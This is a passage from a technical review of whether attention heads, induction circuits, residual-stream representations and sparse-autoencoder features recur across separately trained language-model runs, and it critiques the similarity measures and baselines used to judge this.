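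The experiments therefore support only the claim that the neurons that pass the threshold, taken together, matter to the model's predictions. They don't show that recurring neurons matter more than equally active neurons that do not recur. They also don't test whether two matched neurons have the same effect, because each ablation takes place within one run. To test that, one could remove a neuron from run a and its counterpart from run b and check whether the same predictions get worse in both.

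## Matching attention heads by what they attend to

An attention pattern does not depend on a run's internal coordinates, so researchers can compare the patterns of two heads from different runs entry by entry. For a text of n tokens, each pattern is an n-by-n table. Row 5, for example, holds the weights the head gives to each position when it computes its output at position 5. Researchers still have to search for each head's counterpart in the other run.

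*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) describes a search of this kind between different language models. It scores each head by its highest similarity to any head in a layer of the other model. The paper gives three ways to compare a pair of heads: the size of the difference between the two tables, the correlation of their weights, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Bali and colleagues apply a similar search to repeated runs of one design, using cosine similarity.

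### The stability score

The score takes one run as the reference, or anchor, and has four steps:

1. For each prompt, write out the attention patterns of a head in the anchor and a head in another run as two long vectors, and compute their cosine similarity (the dot product divided by the product of the lengths).
2. Average the result over all the prompts.
3. Repeat this for every candidate head in the other run, and keep the highest average.
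4. Average these best matches over all the other runs.

If Aᵢ(p) is the pattern of head i in the anchor on prompt p, and Bⱼ(p) is the pattern of head j in run m, the stability of head i is

S(i) = average over m of maxⱼ [ average over p of cos(Aᵢ(p), Bⱼ(p)) ]

The stability of a layer is the average over its heads.

Take a prompt of three tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of every pattern is (1, 0, 0). An invented head in run a attends mostly to the previous token, and run b has two candidates:

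| Head | Weights from token 2 | Weights from token 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Run a | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| Run b, candidate 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
| Run b, candidate 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The dot product of the head in run a with candidate 1 is 2.08, and the squared lengths of the two vectors are 2.34 and 1.96. The cosine is 2.08/√(2.34 × 1.96), or about 0.97. For candidate 2, which attends only to the first token, it is 1.9/√(2.34 × 3), or about 0.72. If the cosines on a second prompt are 0.91 and 0.60, the averages are 0.94 and 0.66, so candidate 1 is the match. If the best average in a third run is 0.80, the head's stability is 0.87.

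Several heads can have the same partner, as in the neuron search. The method also sets no similarity threshold, so it measures how similar each head is to its partner rather than counting the heads that recur.

### The models and the prompts

Bali and colleagues trained models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four are smaller models with 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP layers, and one of two optimisers (the rules that turn errors into weight updates). The other two are GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, trained with each optimiser. They ran each smaller configuration 50 times and each GPT-2 configuration five times, for a total of 1,210 runs. They trained the smaller models on two billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text, and the GPT-2 models on nine billion tokens of OpenWebText. A difference between the 8-layer and 12-layer results could therefore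 come from the data as well as the depth, and the 12-layer results are based on far fewer runs.

The main measurements use 100 prompts written by ChatGPT. These are unfinished passages of 15 to 80 tokens, including stories, recipes, meeting notes and a few fragments of code. Heads with a specialised function may rarely perform it on these prompts. Heads can also behave quite differently on a broad range of text than on a specific dataset, according to a Transformer Circuits Thread article on HeadVis, a tool for visualising attention heads. Two heads might therefore look alike on the 100 prompts and differ on other text, or the reverse.

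### How stability changes with depth

In an 8-layer model with MLP layers and 8 heads per layer, stability was close to 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5, the lowest of any layer. Most of the deeper designs had a similar dip. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was about 40% to 80% of the way through the network. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models, and slightly larger in models with 8 heads per layer than in comparable models with 16. The difference between 8 and 16 heads may be partly due to the matching method, since the best match among 16 heads tends to score higher than the best among 8, even when none is a real counterpart.

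A middle-layer head might score low because its counterpart is in a different layer. Bali and colleagues therefore also searched all layers for each head's best match, and found that the best matches of middle-layer heads were spread over more of the network. The wider search cannot lower a head's score. The matches may be scattered because the same function develops at different depths in different runs, in which case the scores should rise to nearly 1 in the wider search. Or the heads may have no close counterpart anywhere, so that the best of many mediocre candidates could be in almost any layer.

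Depth also mattered in a comparison that used the heads' outputs instead of their attention patterns. For each head, Bali and colleagues measured how far apart its outputs were on different prompts, then placed heads with similar tables of distances near each other on a two-dimensional map. Heads from different runs and designs clustered by relative depth. Gurnee and colleagues likewise found that neurons have their best matches at a similar depth. But the clusters do not establish that individual heads have the same function, because all the heads in a layer read from the same residual stream, which may be enough to make their outputs similar.

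### What unrelated heads would score

Gurnee and colleagues used random mixtures of neurons as a baseline. The appendices to Bali and colleagues' paper contain no similar baseline for unrelated heads, so a stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret.

Such a baseline is likely to be well above zero. Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine of two patterns can't be negative either. The first row is also identical in every pattern, which guarantees a cosine of at least 1/n on a prompt of n tokens, though this matters only for very short prompts. Attention sinks could raise the baseline at any prompt length. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes these as cases where the first token receives the most attention although it has little meaning for the text.

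Suppose two heads each give a share s of their attention to the first token and the rest to one other token, but never the same one. Ignoring the first few rows, the cosine of their patterns is

s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

The score is 0.50 when s = 0.5, 0.69 when s = 0.6, and 0.94 when s = 0.8. Two heads that each give 60% of their attention to the first token can therefore score 0.69 even if they attend to no other token in common. The score is higher still if each head spreads the other 40% over many tokens instead of one.

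Studies of other transformers also suggest that many heads look alike. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports that heads in the same layer of BERT often have similar attention distributions. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) describes similar column patterns in nearly all the heads in the last layers, meaning that many positions attend to the same few tokens.

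*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) gives an example of high cosine similarity for unrelated inputs, although it measures attention outputs rather than attention patterns. It compares one attention layer's output for pairs of words that are each split into two tokens. When the words begin with different tokens, the layer's full outputs still have a cosine similarity of 0.739, compared with only 0.144 to 0.231 for three individual heads. A cosine above 0.7 can therefore be ordinary for unrelated inputs in one measurement, even if it would indicate close similarity in another.

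The closest thing to a baseline in Bali and colleagues' data is commonness, the average cosine similarity between a head and the heads in its own layer of the same run. Commonness is high in the early and late layers and low in the middle, roughly as stability is. If all the heads in layer 1 have similar patterns, almost any head in another run's layer 1 will match well, so a stability near 1.0 does not mean that each head has its own counterpart. Heads in the middle layers differ more from one another, so a high score there is less likely to occur by chance. The 0.70 in layer 5 could therefore reflect matches between particular heads more than the 1.0 in layer 1 does.

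Commonness can't replace the missing baseline, because it averages over the heads in a layer while stability takes the best match. A closer equivalent would be each head's best match among the other heads in its own layer. If that were 0.65 in layer 5, a stability of 0.70 would be only slightly higher than the score for different heads in one run, whereas if it were 0.30, resemblance between different heads would not explain most of the 0.70. Near-duplicate heads would make this baseline too strict, so a second one would help, such as the best match when the two runs receive different prompts of the same length. That would preserve similarity due to position, including attention to the first token, and remove similarity due to particular words.

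Even with a baseline, a layer's average stability can hide large differences between its heads. The average is 0.70 when all eight heads have a stability of 0.70, but also when four have 1.0 and four have 0.4.

### Longer prompts

To study the effect of prompt length, Bali and colleagues took 20 passages and cut each to its first 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 words. Stability across runs fell sharply as the prompts grew longer, particularly in the middle layers. They attribute the fall to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts.

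The score itself could also produce a fall, because some pairs of unrelated patterns become less similar as the table grows. A head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the first token agree only in the first two rows, so their cosine is 2/n. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens has a cosine of √(Hₙ/n) with either of them, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. These values follow from the definition:

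| Tokens in the prompt | Previous-token and first-token heads | Even head and either of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The similarity between these heads drops as the prompt grows, even though none of them changes its behaviour. Longer prompts may reveal differences that are hard to see on short ones. If so, the scores on 5-word prompts are too high, and the drop does not mean that the runs diverge on longer text. A separate baseline at each length would show how much of the drop remains unexplained.

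### Weight size and weight decay

Layers whose heads had larger query weights tended to be less stable. A head uses these weights to turn the current position's vector into a query, then compares the query with a key vector from each available position to decide how much attention that position gets. For each design, Bali and colleagues correlated the average size of a layer's query weights with the layer's stability. The correlation was negative in all 18 designs with more than two layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. In the eight two-layer designs, the correlation could only be 1 or −1 because it was calculated from two points, so those results are almost uninformative.

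This pattern led them to compare two optimisers, Adam and AdamW. Adam adjusts the size of each weight's updates using its recent gradients. AdamW does the same but also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, a form of weight decay. Models trained with AdamW had clearly more stable heads in the 8- and 12-layer designs with MLP layers and in all the attention-only designs. In the 2- and 4-layer designs with MLP layers, the gain was small. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, stayed nearly the same on a separate test text, so the extra stability did little or no harm to prediction. AdamW also narrowed the gap between the most and least stable layers, but the least stable layer stayed at the same depth.

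The comparison is fairly clean for the smaller designs, because their settings differ only in the optimiser and its weight decay. For GPT-2 small, the published learning rates also differ (0.00005 for Adam and 0.0001 for AdamW), so the gain in this 12-layer model could come partly from the learning rate.

A larger uncertainty is whether the higher similarity scores mean that the heads agree more closely about which tokens matter. A head applies a softmax to its query–key scores to get attention weights. Larger query weights usually make these scores differ more, which concentrates the attention on fewer tokens. Suppose two heads choose among ten tokens and each attends most to a different one. If each gives 91% of its attention to its top token and 1% to each of the others, the cosine similarity of their attention weights is about 0.02. If the shares are 28% and 8% instead, the similarity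 is about 0.71, although the two heads still attend most to different tokens.

Weight decay could therefore raise stability just by making attention more diffuse. Bali and colleagues checked that AdamW reduces the size of the heads' outputs, which supports their view that it limits the growth of the weights. But this check can't distinguish better matches from more diffuse attention. If AdamW makes the same heads recur, stability should rise by more than the similarity between unrelated heads.

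### Whether unstable heads matter more

Unstable heads would be less of a concern if they had little effect on the model. To test whether they do, Bali and colleagues ablated the heads of the anchor run one at a time, by setting each head's output to zero, and measured how much perplexity rose on their 100 prompts. They then correlated this rise with the heads' stability within each layer.

The correlations were small and noisy, but they tended to become more negative in deeper layers, where removing a less stable head tended to do more damage than removing a more stable one. The paper's abstract states this as a finding about deeper layers in general, while its lay summary limits it to "some deeper layers", which fits the data better. A layer with eight heads provides only eight data points, so a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. For 16 heads,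 the threshold is about ±0.50. A consistent trend across many layers and designs can be informative even if the individual correlations aren't, but it doesn't show that the most important heads are generally the hardest to find again.

Inactive heads could also create the trend. A head that attends almost entirely to the first token will match similar heads in other runs, so it will look very stable. It may also contribute almost nothing, so removing it does little harm. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that, on average, more than 12% of the attention heads in the pretrained models they tested were inactive. Ablating these heads in specific contexts changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by no more than one percentage point. If deeper layers contain more such heads, stable heads will seem less important there, even if stability and importance are unrelated among active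 heads. Recomputing the correlation without the inactive heads would test this explanation.

A head's attention pattern also doesn't show what the head does with the information it reads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* scores heads by how much their output supports the correct answer. On a task where Qwen3-8B had to find information worded differently from the question, ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced answer quality, measured by overlap with the correct text, from 0.401 to zero. Ablating 50 heads chosen by the best competing method reduced it to 0.292. Two heads in different runs could attend to the same tokens but write different information, and the stability score would still count them as a close match.

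### The residual stream and CKA

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was consistently more stable across runs than the heads. Its coordinates differ from run to run, so they compared it across runs with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced for comparing neural network layers.

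CKA compares the relationships between inputs. If both runs place the vectors for "Paris" and "London" close together and the vector for "although" far from both, CKA treats this as agreement, whichever directions the vectors point in. Let X be a table of activations from one run, with a row for each of n inputs, and Y the table for the same inputs in another run. After subtracting the average from each column, compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each is an n-by-n table of dot products between inputs. Linear CKA is then the cosine similarity of the two tables:

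CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

If a rotation R changes X to XR, then K becomes XRRᵀXᵀ, which equals XXᵀ, so the score stays the same. Multiplying all the activations by one constant doesn't change it either. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, CKA identified corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights, where earlier measures failed.

Bali and colleagues used a variant that replaces each dot product with exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs' vectors and σ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. They applied it to the stream after each attention layer adds its output, again on 100 prompts. The choice of optimiser made no major difference. They suggest that training pushes the stream towards a similar representation in every run, which may help explain why runs with different attention patterns make similar predictions.

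CKA can also be high by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that wider representations can score higher merely because the sample is finite, and that this chance baseline grows with the ratio of width to sample size. For two tables of independent random numbers with n rows and d columns, linear CKA is about d/(d + n). The residual stream in the smaller models has 512 coordinates, so if each of the 100 prompts supplies one vector, random numbers of that width would score about 0.84. Real activations vary along far fewer independent directions, so their chance level should be lower, and using every token as a separate input would reduce it further. Still, a high CKA from a small sample is weak evidence of similarity without a correction. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this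 bias, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* finds that its own calibration closely matches the existing corrections.

The sample of 100 prompts may also be too small for a precise score. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models on repeated subsets of a large image collection. It used 10,000 images per subset for linear CKA and 30,000 for a version with a narrow σ, which is more sensitive to which images are sampled. Language models may need fewer inputs, but 100 prompts is only a hundredth of the smaller subset size.

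The score can also be too low or too high regardless of sample size. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove that moving a single input's vector far enough away can sharply reduce linear CKA between two otherwise identical sets of activations. Moving a group of inputs can do the same, even in a direction that the next layer ignores, which leaves the network's output unchanged. They also altered networks so that CKA rose or fell substantially while the networks behaved almost as before. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that duplicating features or rescaling them unequally can lower linear CKA between representations that match in other respects. The directions with the most variation dominate the score, so two runs can score high while differing in low-variation directions that matter for particular predictions.

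These faults make it hard to say how much more stable the residual stream is than the heads. A CKA of 0.9 can't be compared directly with a pattern similarity of 0.7, because the two scores have different chance levels and are unaffected by different kinds of changes. Even measures designed for the same purpose can conflict. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt note in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* that common measures often disagree about whether networks that differ only in their starting weights have similar representations.

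It is still plausible that the stream is more similar across runs than the head outputs are. The stream holds the sum of what the components write, so two runs can divide the same work differently among their heads and still reach similar totals. It also starts with a representation of the tokens, which gives the runs something in common before any head acts. To test whether the heads' contributions make the stream more similar, researchers could apply CKA to both the head outputs and the stream, calibrate each score against its own chance level, and check whether the stream still scores higher after they subtract the initial token vectors.

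## Testing for a named mechanism: induction heads and previous-token heads

Researchers can check whether a particular mechanism recurs by writing a test for its function, applying the test to each head of each run, and counting the runs in which at least one head passes. They don't have to pair heads across runs or align coordinates, because they test each run separately. Unlike a search for matching heads, which compares every head in one run with every head in another whatever they do, this method finds only functions that someone has thought to test for, so it can't measure what fraction of a model recurs.

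The best-studied mechanism is the induction head, which continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two scores computable for any head.

### The two-head circuit

Take the text "cup moss seven cup". The word "moss" followed "cup" the first time, so it is a reasonable guess for the next word. In the simplest induction circuit, two heads in different layers produce this guess:

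1. At "moss", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and writes into the residual stream that this token was "cup".
2. At the second "cup", the induction head searches for a position whose previous token was "cup". The information that the first head wrote at "moss" matches, so the induction head attends there.
3. The induction head copies "moss" to the current position, which raises its score as the next token.

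The first head is called a previous-token head. Without it, the vector at "moss" would contain no information about "cup" for the induction head to match. The circuit therefore needs at least two layers. It works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in the training data.

Some models reach the same result in a different way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a circuit that uses token positions. An earlier head attends from the second "cup" to the first one and copies its position. The induction head then attends to the token after the first "cup", which is "moss". Two heads can therefore pass the same functional test while belonging to circuits that use different algorithms.

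### Scoring a head on random tokens

Olsson and colleagues test heads on sequences of random tokens. In ordinary text, a head reading "cup" could attend to an earlier "moss" because "moss" is a plausible next word, whether or not it followed "cup" before. In a random sequence, the only clue to the next token is what followed the earlier "cup". A head must show two properties to count as an induction head.

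The first is prefix matching, in which the head attends to the token that came after an earlier copy of the current one. To measure it, they generate 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeat the block four times. The score is the average share of attention that the head gives to the correct earlier tokens. In the shorter sequence "cup moss seven cup moss seven", the correct targets for the last three tokens are the first "moss", the first "seven" and the second "cup". If a head gives these targets 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of its attention, respectively, its score is 0.7.

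The second property is copying, which depends on what the head writes. The test takes the head's direct effect on the token scores, subtracts the average effect, and sets negative values to zero. It then calculates the attended token's share of the remaining increase across the tokens in the sample. After rescaling, 1 means the head raises only the attended token's score, and −1 means it raises only the scores of other tokens.

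For a previous-token head, the score is simply the average attention from each token to the one before it, measured on ordinary text.

These scores are continuous, so the number of heads counted as induction heads in a run depends on the threshold. Olsson and colleagues report that a clear subset of heads scores far above chance, but the separation is sharper in their small models than in their large ones. The choice of threshold therefore affects the count less in small models.

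### The first survey

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers. Most were small models with one to six layers, with or without MLP layers, trained on one of two datasets. The largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Every model with more than one layer in their three main series formed induction heads, and no ordinary one-layer model did.

The survey doesn't compare random seeds, because it includes only one training run of each model. Models trained on the same dataset also saw the same examples in the same order. Induction heads recurred across large changes in size and architecture, so they probably also recur when only the seed changes. But the survey can't show how much their number, timing or strength varies from one run to the next.

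The heads formed abruptly, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens according to the article's main discussion, or 1 to 3 billion for the small models according to its technical details. In the large models, the change came about 1–2% of the way through training. The small models have a checkpoint every 50 steps, so the timing of their change is well resolved. The large models have checkpoints only each time the step count doubles, so two of them could differ almost twofold in timing and still appear to change together.

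The timing also depends on the model's design. In one experiment, Olsson and colleagues let each attention head mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it, so that a single layer could do what the whole circuit does. One-layer models with this change showed the same abrupt improvement in using earlier text, and two-layer models showed it sooner than usual. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the heads emerge more slowly when the context is longer. Runs that differ only in their seeds share these settings, which is one reason to expect similar timing.

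Two outside researchers commented on the original article. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that induction heads appeared reliably in two-layer attention-only models, often with one previous-token head in the first layer and one induction head in the second. Tom Lieberum, then a student at the University of Amsterdam, found probable induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards.

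### Four runs of a two-layer model

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, provide a direct comparison of seeds. They studied four runs of a model with three million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. The runs had different starting weights and a different order of training batches. An earlier analysis had identified these heads in each run, numbered from 0 to 7 within their layer:

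| Run | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Current-token head (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 3 |

All four runs contain the circuit, so its function recurs. The head numbers are arbitrary. The circuit occupies the same layers in every run because the previous-token head must come before the induction head, and a two-layer model allows only one such arrangement.

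Runs 1 and 4 have two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while runs 2 and 3 have only one of each. Under a functional criterion, induction heads recur in 100% of the runs. Under one-to-one matching, one of the two induction heads in run 1 would have no matching induction head in run 2. The two kinds together make up a quarter of the heads in runs 1 and 4 and an eighth in runs 2 and 3, so even a mechanism that recurs in every run can account for a different share of the heads in each.

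A measurement that doesn't rely on attention scores supports the identification. Wang and colleagues describe each head by its susceptibilities, which they compute by perturbing the model's weights at random and measuring how the overall loss caused by changes in that head covaries with the loss on a particular token. They then look for the main patterns in how these values differ between tokens. In all four runs, the second-strongest pattern distinguishes the previous-token, current-token and induction heads from the rest. In run 1, this pattern accounts for only 2.6% of the variance, while the strongest accounts for 95%.

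In run 1, the previous-token heads began to form before the induction heads, as expected from the circuit. The stages of training began and ended at only slightly different times in the other runs. By the end of training, all four models also distinguished spaces by how many other spaces came before them, but this structure developed less consistently. In a two-dimensional map of the susceptibilities, the tokens involved split off early in training in runs 1 and 2, but not in runs 3 and 4. Such maps can distort distances, so this is tentative evidence that runs can reach a similar result along different paths.

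### Previous-token heads in 36 Pythia runs

Four runs are too few to rule out frequent failures. If half of all runs lacked the circuit, there would still be about a 6% chance that all four had it. Trott tested a simpler function in many more runs. He looked for previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads, in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes: 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. His input text was ten English stories of about 1,000 words each.

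For a sentence of n tokens, his score for head h is

R(h) = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

where A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j. He took the highest score of any head in the run and followed it over 16 checkpoints. It rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, in the runs of every size. If 8% of runs had no such rise, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing it in all 36.

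Trott then fitted one smooth curve to all the runs, predicting the maximum score from only the logarithm of the training step. The curve accounted for 95% of the variance in the score (R² = 0.95), so model size, seed and everything else account for the remaining 5%. He also correlated the curves of individual runs, and the average correlation was 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes.

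These figures are less precise about timing than they look. Most of the variance comes from the large rise that every run goes through, so a modest difference in when the rise begins would hardly lower R². Any two curves that start low and end high also tend to be strongly correlated. There are no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so a run that changed at step 550 could look the same as one that changed at step 950. The evidence supports a shared window for the rise, between about steps 500 and 2,000.

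Larger models had an earlier onset, a steeper rise and a higher peak. The higher peak may be partly due to taking the maximum over more heads, since the 410M model has 384 heads and the 14M model has 24.

In Olsson and colleagues' main discussion, induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A Pythia step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so this corresponds to roughly steps 1,200 to 2,400. On that timing, previous-token heads would appear just before the induction heads that depend on them. But the two studies used different models and data, so measuring both kinds of head in the same Pythia runs would test the order better.

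The position of these heads was less consistent than their timing. In the 14M runs, the strongest previous-token heads tended to be in layer 3 or 4. Across the four sizes, later layers attended less to the previous token on average, with some sign of a peak in the middle of the network. Trott concludes that the timing of these heads is systematic but their position is not.

### Heads that help resolve word meaning

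In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used the same nine 14M seeds to study a more complex function, the use of context to interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each pair of sentences, they measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the ambiguous word, then calculated how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. In the main 14M model, the distances accounted for 15% of the variance in the ratings.

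They also measured how much each head attended from the ambiguous word to the word that clarified it. In all nine seeds, this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the models' ability to separate the meanings changed sharply at similar checkpoints. The head that attended most to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

The strongest head's exact layer varies between runs, but its approximate depth recurs. The 14M model has six layers, and if each run's strongest head were equally likely to be in any of them, the chance that all nine would fall in the same two neighbouring layers would be only about 1 in 4,000. The seed seems to determine which of the two layers the head occupies, while something common to all the runs keeps it near the middle.

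The result may not be independent of the one for previous-token heads. In the test sentences, the clarifying word always comes immediately before the ambiguous one, so any previous-token head will attend to it. Rivière and Trott checked for this in the main 14M model by inserting a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The head that had attended most to the clarifying word, giving it 0.76 of its attention on average, now attended mainly to "of". Another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". When the clarifying word was a verb or a noun elsewhere in the sentence, mostly different heads attended to it.

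The comparison across seeds used only the original sentences. The strongest head in many of those runs may therefore be a previous-token head, which would explain why the two studies found the same timing and two layers. In the 410M model, several heads still attended to the clarifying word after these changes, but the seed comparison didn't include that size.

### Five kinds of correspondence

These results bear on Trott's five axes of correspondence. He places induction heads on four of them:

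| Axis | What the two components share | Claim about induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | They meet the same functional definition | Heads that meet it appear in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training | They follow similar trajectories |
| Positional | They have the same layer or relative depth | They tend to be at a similar relative depth |
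| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way | They work with previous-token heads |
| Configurational | They occupy a similar region of weight space or activation space | No claim |

The functional claim has the most support, which comes from the survey of many model sizes and the four seeds of one small model. Both also support the developmental claim, as far as the checkpoints can show.

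The claim that induction heads form at a fixed relative depth is weaker. Trott bases it on Olsson and colleagues, but their results show that the depth varies with the model's design. Induction heads formed in the last layer of the small attention-only models, but more often in the second-to-last layer of the five- and six-layer models with MLPs. In the models with 24 and 40 layers, most formed in the first half of the network. The relative depth may still be fixed across seeds of one design.

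Trott treats the relational claim as true by definition, because an induction head belongs to an induction circuit, but this depends on how induction heads are defined. The tests on random tokens don't require a previous-token head, and the position-based circuit in GPT-2 has a different kind of earlier head. Researchers who identify induction heads by these tests therefore have to measure their relation to a previous-token head in each run.

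Trott thinks function is probably the only axis strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same. He uses the other axes to describe how functionally equivalent circuits differ, and argues that agreement on several of them should increase confidence that the circuits are really the same. This argument is strongest when the axes are independent. If two runs share their architecture, data and training schedule, similar timing may reflect those conditions more than the circuits themselves.

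### Whether the tests are too easy to pass

A loose definition makes recurrence easy to find. Every transformer attends to previous tokens to some extent, and a researcher who takes the highest score among hundreds of heads will always find a candidate. The risk is greater for the previous-token test. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a 20-token sentence has a previous-token score of about 0.14, but its prefix-matching score on the random-token test is about 0.03. Three induction heads that Olsson and colleagues highlight in their largest model have prefix-matching scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94, far above what diffuse attention could produce.

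A test based on attention alone can misidentify induction heads. Some of the models with more than 16 layers contain a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads attend to the right token but lower its probability relative to others, which is nearly the opposite of what an induction head does. Trott acknowledges that his own study has the same limit, since attending to the previous token is necessary for a previous-token head but doesn't establish what the head contributes to the model's predictions.

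Researchers can answer the objection by ablating the heads that pass. Rivière and Trott did this in the main 14M model by zeroing the weights that determine where two candidate heads attend. As a control, they did the same to two other heads in the same layer. Ablating the candidates reduced R² by about 0.03 more than ablating the controls, a large difference when the intact model's R² is 0.15. In the 410M model, the difference averaged only about 0.001 and disappeared in the best-performing layer. Rivière and Trott suggest that this model's many heads have overlapping functions.

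Within a single training run, ablating one of the 14M model's two heads did more harm early on, and ablating the other did more harm later. A function can therefore be present throughout training even though the head that matters most for it changes.

Ablation shows that a head matters, but not whether it works by the expected mechanism. Scherlis used a stricter test, replacing each head's attention scores with an idealised version and measuring how much of the loss difference caused by ablation this recovered. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

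So far, these causal tests are better evidence for the definitions than for recurrence. Rivière and Trott ablated heads only in the main release of each model, and Olsson and colleagues had only one run per design. To show that the function recurs in the stronger sense, researchers would need to repeat the ablation or replacement in every seed and compare the effects. The 36 Pythia runs would suit this, since the candidate heads are already easy to find.

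### What induction heads contribute to in-context learning

We would learn little about how models work from the recurrence of induction heads if those heads did little. Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as the improvement in prediction as a text gets longer. They measure it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) in the same period of training in which induction heads formed.

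In small attention-only models, ablating heads one at a time indicated that induction heads produce almost all of this improvement. The evidence is weaker for small models with MLP layers, where removing a head can also disrupt later neurons. There were no ablations for the large models. Other kinds of heads that combine information across layers may form at the same time and contribute to the same improvement. Trott, citing two papers from 2025, notes that researchers still debate how directly induction heads are involved.

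This uncertainty limits what one can infer about recurrence from a passed test. The three high-scoring heads in the 13-billion-parameter model all copy random sequences, but one also helps with translation and another recognises abstract patterns, such as a month followed by an animal. An induction head in another run could pass the same test without doing either. The random-token test can establish that literal copying recurs, but checking whether the more abstract functions recur with it would require separate tests on translated or patterned text in each run.

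## Counting features when only the autoencoder's seed changes

Researchers who compare features across runs first need to know how consistent SAEs are. If two language models had exactly the same features but SAEs reliably found only half of them, dictionaries from the two models would match only in part.

To measure how much an autoencoder's seed affects which features it learns, researchers train several sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with different seeds on one finished model. The match rate between these SAEs is the baseline for comparing separately trained models. Only a rate below that baseline would suggest that the models themselves differ.

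### How to pair latents

Each latent has an encoder vector (its row of E), which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector (its column of D), which it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers compare these vectors between latents by cosine similarity. Two latents can have decoder vectors that point in nearly the same direction but be active on different inputs, so a match on one vector doesn't guarantee a match on the other.

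As with neurons, researchers also need a pairing rule. The nearest-neighbour rule lets several latents share a partner, like the semi-matching of neurons. One-to-one matching doesn't, and researchers compute it with the Hungarian algorithm. Here are invented similarities for two small SAEs:

| | Latent 1 in SAE B | Latent 2 in SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 in SAE A | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Latent 2 in SAE A | 0.80 | 0.20 |

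Under the nearest-neighbour rule, both latents in A match latent 1 in B, with similarities of 0.95 and 0.80, and both pass a threshold of 0.7. One-to-one matching maximises total similarity, so it pairs latent 1 with latent 1 and latent 2 with latent 2 (0.95 + 0.20 = 1.15) instead of the reverse (0.30 + 0.80 = 1.10). Latent 2 in A then has a similarity of only 0.20 to its partner, and the match rate falls from 100% to 50%.

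Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, apply one-to-one matching twice, once to the encoder vectors and once to the decoder vectors. They count a latent as shared only if it has the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7. They call the remaining latents "unpaired", but called them "orphans" in the preprint (Paulo and Belrose, 2025).

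A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is a stricter standard than it may seem, because random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Even the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15. Real activations don't fill the space evenly, so the chance level for SAEs is probably somewhat higher.

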